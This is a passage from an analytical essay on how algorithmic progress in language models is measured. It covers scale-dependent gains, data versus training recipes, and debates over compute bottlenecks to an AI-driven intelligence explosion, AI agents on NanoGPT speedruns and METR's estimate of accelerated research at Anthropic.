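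A factor of nine is probably too large to apply to the whole estimate. Dividing the yearly growth rate by nine would reduce 22,000-fold progress to about threefold, since 3⁹ is close to 22,000. Experiments on very small models have found more than threefold progress.

### Rebuilding the old methods

Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers control both the algorithm and the compute, and Gundlach and colleagues did this on a small scale. Their ablations, described earlier, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain for a modern Transformer over an LSTM, at a loss that the Transformer reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOPs. From other papers, they took gains of about 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. All four gains multiply to about 76, and the figure of 22,000 is about 290 times that.

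To look for the rest, the team trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers, which had four components switched back to early versions. The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. For each type, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and fitted a curve to choose the rates for the main runs. They then measured how quickly the reducible loss fell as compute grew:

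| | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |

The four newer components hardly changed the slope, but replacing the LSTM with a Transformer changed it a lot. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so f(C) grows in proportion to C^0.28 (1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093 = 0.28). Each tenfold rise in C therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.9, close to the doubling in the worked example.

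The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting mistaken advice about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended that a team with 100 times more compute make its model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each. Later work traced the error to the small size of the models Kaplan's team used, to parameters the team had left out of the count and to a warm-up period that was the same length in every run.

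Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla law is correct and calculated how much compute Kaplan's older rule wastes. Their formula gives the gain from switching as a factor of about 1.1 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. A comparison at the two lower budgets would have shown almost no reason to switch. The calculation also assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

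The team then extended all its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

| | Gain | Share of total, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the same changes bring only about a 20-fold improvement. Ten years of Moore's law would bring a 32-fold improvement, so people who trained small models gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

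Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute of notable models, or about 6.7 powers of ten from 2012 to 2023. Algorithms add 3.5 powers of ten, but only 1.3 of those were available at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, roughly the compute at the start of the period. By this rough estimate, about two thirds of the growth in effective compute came directly from more compute, a fifth from algorithms that needed the extra compute to show their full benefit, and an eighth from algorithms that would have helped without it.

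The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest runs used between 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, estimated at six operations per parameter per token, so the curves extend about five powers of ten beyond the data. Over that distance, a small error in slope leads to a very large error in the estimate. When the team held the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

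An error of that size is possible. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs. With better settings, LSTMs might improve faster with scale. The study also used passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers have a larger advantage on long texts, so the study could have understated their gain.

The new estimate also agrees less closely with the older one than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of 3,360 for 2012 to 2023 with the older 22,000 and report a remaining 6.5-fold gap, but Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000 for a period that starts in 2014. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but they don't establish how large it was in 2023.

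When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers uses more compute each year but keeps the same design. Its efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while Gundlach and colleagues put its gain over ordinary Transformers at a constant factor of 2. If the gain from mixtures of experts increases with compute, as some evidence suggests, the gain over ordinary Transformers would grow too. Extending the 63 per cent rate into the future predicts how far LSTMs would fall behind, which is of little use for deciding what to build next.

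### Better data

Ho and colleagues' method counts better data as algorithmic progress, while Gundlach and colleagues' experiments leave it out. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that better data explains most of the progress people credit to algorithms. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, much of it similar to benchmark questions. Millidge presented this as an opinion from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute.

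In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) picked one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They compared scores on ten fairly easy question-answering tests, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data. Six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes gave 3.7.

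The paper describes the gains from new recipes and new data as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The gains overlap much more when measured in compute. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold gain, but the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold. The new recipes are equivalent to 3.7 times as much compute with the old data, but only about 1.25 times as much with the new data. Data contributes more than the recipes whichever is counted first, but the ratio between them depends on the order.

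The result may not hold for large models. Careful filtering matters most when a model is small, and Mohri and colleagues found that it can eventually do harm. Several of the newer recipes were also meant to keep large runs stable or to reduce the compute needed for long texts, and neither benefit appears at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Patel and Han themselves think better recipes mattered mainly because they made much larger runs possible. If so, the recipes' contribution appears in the statistics as growth in compute.

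Data can also inflate the apparent benefit of a new design. Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size using a fifteenth of the training tokens. In the controlled comparison, Canon layers saved 30 per cent, a factor of about 1.4. Most of the remaining factor of ten probably comes from better text, partly rewritten by other language models, and from Meta training its model far past the point where extra tokens help much. The token count doesn't include the compute used for the rewriting.

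### What the annual figures measure

Published rates of progress range from about 1.3-fold to tenfold a year, largely because they measure different things:

| | What counts as progress | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes (2026) | Changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer | At most about 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text collections, tested at up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1.6 |
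| Gundlach and colleagues | Training methods without data, at the compute of notable models | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Anything that lowers the compute needed for a given loss, including data | About 3 |
| Amodei (2025) | Anything that makes training cheaper, apparently including better use of hardware | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | All of the above except hardware, plus training after the main run | About 10 (80% range: 2 to 50) |

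The lowest figure comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes thinks that changes to the learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes and 2 for anything that Gundlach and colleagues missed. He counts long-context methods, hardware optimisation, data and new kinds of training separately and thinks several of them matter a great deal, so his tenfold limit is compatible with much faster progress overall.

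Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, which would compound to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Even allowing for slower progress at first, Byrnes calculates that Amodei must believe the gain was at least 3,000-fold, and suspects that this includes some improvements counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and use falls to 40 per cent until engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers have achieved a real 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60 per cent would count it twice by adding the recovery.

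Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models, while Amodei has a great deal. But the passage Byrnes quotes doesn't break down the fourfold figure, so outsiders can't check how much of it comes from ideas.

Byrnes applied his categories to nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, optimisation 2.5 and data 8. These numbers multiply to 600, but many other combinations would too, and he measured none of the factors separately. The example shows that training costs can fall 600-fold without algorithms improving by that much.

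Epoch AI's figure of tenfold a year is Ho's best guess for all gains combined, including those from reasoning training and artificial data. He points out that this rate would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not very different, and concludes that data and scale-dependent gains must explain much of it. Direct comparisons between released models can't yet show how much each contributes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried such comparisons, but its estimated rates varied very widely and it had too few models to test whether the gains depended on scale.

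The answer also depends on whether we ask about the best models or about matching older ones with less compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025. They estimated how scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, depended on compute, release period and developer. Progress shared by all developers was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute over about 18 months. In the same data, the compute of the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, and the paper attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute.

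By contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of 15 per cent on the same test fell 50-fold because methods and data improved.

Giving each developer its own level of efficiency answers part of Whitfill's objection, but models from the same developer still differ widely. After adjusting for release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If companies save their best recipes for their largest runs, this analysis attributes to compute some of the gains that came from the recipes.

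## Whether the next important idea could be found with little compute

Finding an idea, validating it and profiting from it can take very different amounts of compute. A researcher finds an idea when a first experiment suggests that it works, and validates it by collecting enough evidence to justify an expensive run. A company profits from it by training a large model that uses it. So although progress has come with ever larger training runs, people didn't necessarily need large runs to find the ideas behind them.

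Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total. They ran on one machine with eight graphics processors. GPT-4, which builds on that design, took about 500,000 times as much compute to train. A small group could find the next important idea if testing it takes similarly little compute, but only a few rich companies could if its benefits appear only in large models. The amount of compute needed also affects how far export controls on chips can slow research, and whether AI systems that do research could speed up their own development without more hardware.

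### The largest gains and the experiments behind them

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted seven well-known advances into two groups. They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, at low compute and helps a lot at high compute. A compute-independent advance gives similar gains at both. They estimated each gain from published papers, then trained small language models to test five of the seven:

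| | Gain estimated from papers | Measured gain, 50 million parameters | Measured gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute-dependent** | | | |
| Transformer | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| **Compute-independent** | | | |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
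| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Rotary embedding encodes token positions, and FlashAttention computes ordinary attention faster without changing the result.

Henry Josephson, one of the team, concluded from this work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain, and that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If so, AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would struggle to find the most important ideas.

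The experiments give little support to the claim that the next important idea could be found with little compute. The larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, and neither of the two most important advances was tested. The three advances that supposedly help at every scale lost half their combined gain when the model doubled in size, so by this evidence their benefit also depends on compute, but shrinks as compute grows. One result also looks like an error. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the baseline's 3.542. Under the paper's definition, that should give a gain of at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96.

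Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Josephson should have asked whether people running mostly small experiments can find ideas that work at large scale, even if those ideas don't work equally well at small scale. The Transformer, the mixture of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in papers whose largest runs used about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which one modern graphics processor can do in less than a day. Greenblatt thinks the first promising results probably took 5 to 100 times less compute. A gain that grows with compute can also be predictable, as Shazeer's calculation of memory traffic for multi-query attention shows.

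The Transformer's entry in the table supports Greenblatt's view. The 20- to 50-fold estimate comes from translation models that used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so researchers measured the paper's largest gain in small runs. Josephson defines an advance as compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scale and "continue or accelerate", which seems to describe the Transformer. Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers may often find compute-dependent ideas in small experiments, and say their labels describe where the benefits are largest.

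Greenblatt acknowledges that his three examples are not a fair sample. They are famous because their gains were large, and large gains are easier to notice in a small experiment. The modern versions of these ideas probably took much more compute to develop, and the unpublished methods of leading companies may be harder to predict from small tests. Josephson adds that an experiment those companies consider small may use hundreds of processors.

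### The compute behind 36 innovations

A larger sample comes from Barnett, who listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pre-training, the main stage of training on text. For each one, Barnett added up the compute of every model trained for the paper that introduced it. Grouped by size, the estimates look like this:

| Compute used in the paper (FLOPs) | Innovations | Examples |
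|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | Ways of splitting a model across many processors |
| Below 10²⁰ | 5 | Transformer, AdamW, rotary position embedding |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 4 | SwiGLU, RMS norm, FlashAttention |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | 6 | Grouped-query attention |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 5 | Llama 3's scaling laws |
| Above 10²³ | 7 | Chinchilla's scaling laws, DeepSeek's mixture of experts |

Half of the innovations took fewer than 10²¹ FLOPs, about 1/200 of SmolLM3's main run. Barnett concluded that even capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have blocked only about half of them.

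Most of the nine innovations in the group that used the least compute are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so checking that the answer is unchanged doesn't require training a model to the end. But testing them can require a lot of hardware for a short time. One method of splitting up a model used negligible compute in total but ran on a cluster as powerful as several hundred of Nvidia's H100 processors.

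Leaving out the negligible cases, the compute per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. All five innovations in the group below 10²⁰ date from 2021 or earlier, and six of the seven that used the most compute appeared in October 2023 or later. Perhaps the ideas that need little compute are running out. But researchers also run larger experiments simply because they have more chips, and Barnett recorded the compute they used, which may be far more than they needed.

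Some of the growth in compute comes from validation, because later papers had to show that a known idea worked in a particular form at a useful size. The original mixture of experts and multi-query attention each needed about 10¹⁹ FLOPs. DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, and grouped-query attention, a refinement of multi-query attention, took 1.9 × 10²¹.

Barnett's figures leave out closed models, failed experiments, the earlier work an idea built on, and later papers that tested it at scale. The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, so the half that a cap would have allowed, which includes the Transformer, could have contributed much more or much less than half of the progress.

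### A new paradigm on one graphics processor

Everything in that catalogue improves a language model. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects the decisive idea to be a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out far better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects the new algorithm to reach it with startlingly little compute.

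Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing and can learn farming, physics or how to run a company. Its design has to fit into a small genome, so it can't be extremely complicated, but nobody has worked it out yet. Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could train from scratch to human level on about one gaming graphics processor. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what the largest language models used in 2022, which would be about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, a tenth of SmolLM3's run.

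Byrnes also expects very little research between the first impressive result and superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, spread over two years at most. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, which gives them a great deal of human knowledge. An algorithm that has to work everything out for itself would seem useless for most of its development. By the time it could do something that language models can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Once its developers had done the considerable work of getting it to the level of a skilled human, they needed to do little more to get it far beyond that level.

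A natural objection is that a new paradigm would need a long series of algorithmic advances, as language models did. Byrnes added a reply in July 2026, citing his later essay on algorithmic progress. He thinks people exaggerate that series, and that the real part of it arose because language models depend on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like algorithm wouldn't.

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt answered that before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, somebody will have a weaker, less efficient version of the same algorithm, and a company with a large cluster can make up for the inefficiency with more compute. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before training on a gaming processor is possible. Developers could also combine an early version with language models or train it partly on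 human examples, which would make progress more gradual. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either, since modern language models took years to develop even though thirty pages would be enough to explain how one works.

Greenblatt also disputes the Go example. He estimates that going from skilled human level to strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. Another commenter pointed out that evolution proceeds by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. Byrnes replied that the parts may be useful to an animal without giving an AI anything that language models lack.

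The disagreement is about whether a half-finished version of the idea would work well enough for anyone to notice. Language models and most other technologies improved gradually, which favours Greenblatt, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rare. He compared the missing idea to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize, and argued that a proof could be hard to find without being complicated. He also cited causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, where confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. People may well have missed a simple idea about learning for just as long, but that doesn't show that a half-finished version of it would look useless.

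### What a toy demonstration could show

A small demonstration of a new learning algorithm could show that it works and that it beats a well-tuned baseline on the same data. The demonstration would be more persuasive if the same settings worked on several unrelated tasks, because Byrnes claims that one algorithm can learn anything. It couldn't show how well the algorithm would do with a hundred million times as much compute.

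A new method might show a compute-equivalent gain of 3 when the old method uses 10¹⁷ FLOPs. If the gain doubles with every tenfold rise in compute, it reaches about 950 at GPT-4's scale, close to the thousandfold saving that Byrnes expects, but if it is constant, it is still 3 at that scale. A single small test can't distinguish these cases. Tests at 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs would show whether the gain is growing, but predicting the gain at GPT-4's scale would still require extrapolating eight powers of ten beyond the data.

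A disappointing demonstration is even harder to interpret. Byrnes predicts that the algorithm will look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes very powerful, so a long series of weak results would not count against his view, which makes it difficult to test in advance. The clearest evidence against it would be a brain-like algorithm that becomes useful and then improves slowly for years.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

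Economists approach the question by asking whether research labour can replace experiment compute. If thinking harder can make up for running fewer experiments, many AI systems doing research could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson examined this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without more hardware.

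Davidson starts from a standard formula for combining two inputs. With equal weights, the pace of progress is

pace = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is experiment compute, L is research labour and both start at 1. The parameter ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace can never exceed ½^(1/ρ). These are the results when compute stays fixed:

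| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson cites economic estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, including one of about −0.4 for American factories. If ρ were the same for AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed it up less than sixfold.

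Davidson doubts that estimates from ordinary businesses apply to AI research. The economic studies measured what happens when a business has somewhat more workers, and nobody has tested the formula on a thousandfold increase or on workers who become much smarter. AI researchers can also design better experiments, stop bad ones early and run them on smaller models, which factories have no close equivalent for. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same number of chips. Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would allow a large acceleration before compute became a serious limit. He put the chance of a hundred-thousandfold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

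A sceptic may object that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. Davidson replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is his weakest argument, because the growing advantage of old ideas such as the Transformer could have kept measured progress steady even as new ideas became harder to find.

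Greenblatt, commenting on the essay, objected to the formula because it limits the gains from adding compute alone as well as those from adding labour alone. With ρ at −0.4, a laboratory whose only computer was a person with an abacus could expect at most a sixfold speed-up from modern chips, which is absurd. The results depend on which input is scarce at the start, and giving the two equal weights means assuming that neither is.

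*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the relationship from AI companies' spending, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as businesses do when they can replace workers with machines. In Davidson's formula, the estimate corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which means there is no ceiling.

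Then they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. The price of each such experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies still spent a growing share on compute, which is what we would expect if nothing could replace those experiments. This estimate implies that adding labour without adding large experiments brings no progress.

The same 27 observations support both extremes, depending on what people think counts as an experiment. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Later work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, leaves limits on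 experiment compute out of its model.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill argue that statistics like these can't take the debate much further and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each group discovers, and testing how well methods found in small runs work in large ones. They also want to know how much progress comes from data, which Patel and Han have since begun to measure.

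Assigning budgets at random would avoid a problem with Barnett's catalogue, in which well-funded researchers may differ from others in skill as well as in hardware. Randomising team size too would directly test whether extra people can replace experiments. For example, 40 teams could each get two or eight people and either 1 or 10 units of compute. If a larger team helps only when it also has the larger budget, labour is a poor replacement for experiments. Someone would have to test every team's best idea at the same larger scale, and as Ho and Whitfill admit, few organisations can afford a test at the scale of the largest models.

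### AI agents that run thousands of small experiments

AI agents make this kind of research easier to study because they can run many experiments that use little compute, without supervision. A popular test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, based on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, that spent two weeks on a version of the contest scored by training steps. They could change the optimizer, the schedules, the starting parameters and some other hyperparameters. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, while the best human entry took 2,990.

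The agents made about 10,000 runs, which took 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 processors. If the processors worked at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that is roughly 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Small experiments can add up to a lot of compute if most of them fail. Each experiment here was tiny, but the search for a 2 per cent improvement used about 500 times as much compute as all the experiments in the Transformer paper.

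Agents have improved quickly since then. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record had fallen to 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 in under nine days, which closed 82 per cent of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the cost of progress by AI agents and by people. It estimated that human contestants needed about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. According to The Decoder, METR then let six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each. The best model made progress more cheaply than people until it had spent about $3,300, while the worst was more expensive than people from the start. METR considers these figures very uncertain.

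A speedrun record doesn't show that an agent found a new idea, since the rules also reward better tuning, or that the improvement would help a large model. At least one idea from the contest did help a large model. Muon, the optimizer whose advantage Wen and Qiu disagree about, became known through a speedrun record in 2024, and Kimi K2's developers later used a version of it to train their trillion-parameter model. But people found Muon, not an agent, and one success is little evidence about whether the many other record-setting changes would help large models.

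Some of the agents' discoveries avoid this problem. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve cut the training time of the company's language models by 1 per cent. METR (2026) lists it among agents that have sped up the low-level code running on graphics processors. Such code can be checked without training a large model, as can the nine innovations in Barnett's catalogue that needed the least compute. METR's list also includes autoresearch, a project in which an agent sped up the training of nanochat, the small public model mentioned earlier. But METR cautions that people mostly report successes, and that it is hard to tell how much human effort each one replaced.

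Testing transfer would be simple in principle. A team could take an agent's 20 best changes from a model with 124 million parameters, retune the baseline, and compare models with and without the changes at 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. Because the agent chose those changes from thousands of noisy runs, some would probably fail even if the team repeated the test at the original size with new seeds.

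### Faster progress at Anthropic

Leading companies already use AI throughout their research, so their pace of progress might show whether AI labour is overcoming the limits on compute. METR staff studied this inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, holding about 15 interviews and viewing internal data on compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

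Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

An index of finished models measures the combined effect of more labour, more compute and better data, so it can't separate their effects. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it calls that judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

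Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns had yet appeared. But a compute bottleneck would be hard to see at a twofold speed-up. Every row in the table of Davidson's formula allows research to go about twice as fast, including the row where that is the limit. The rows differ clearly only when labour grows a hundredfold or more while compute stays fixed, whereas Anthropic's compute was also growing.
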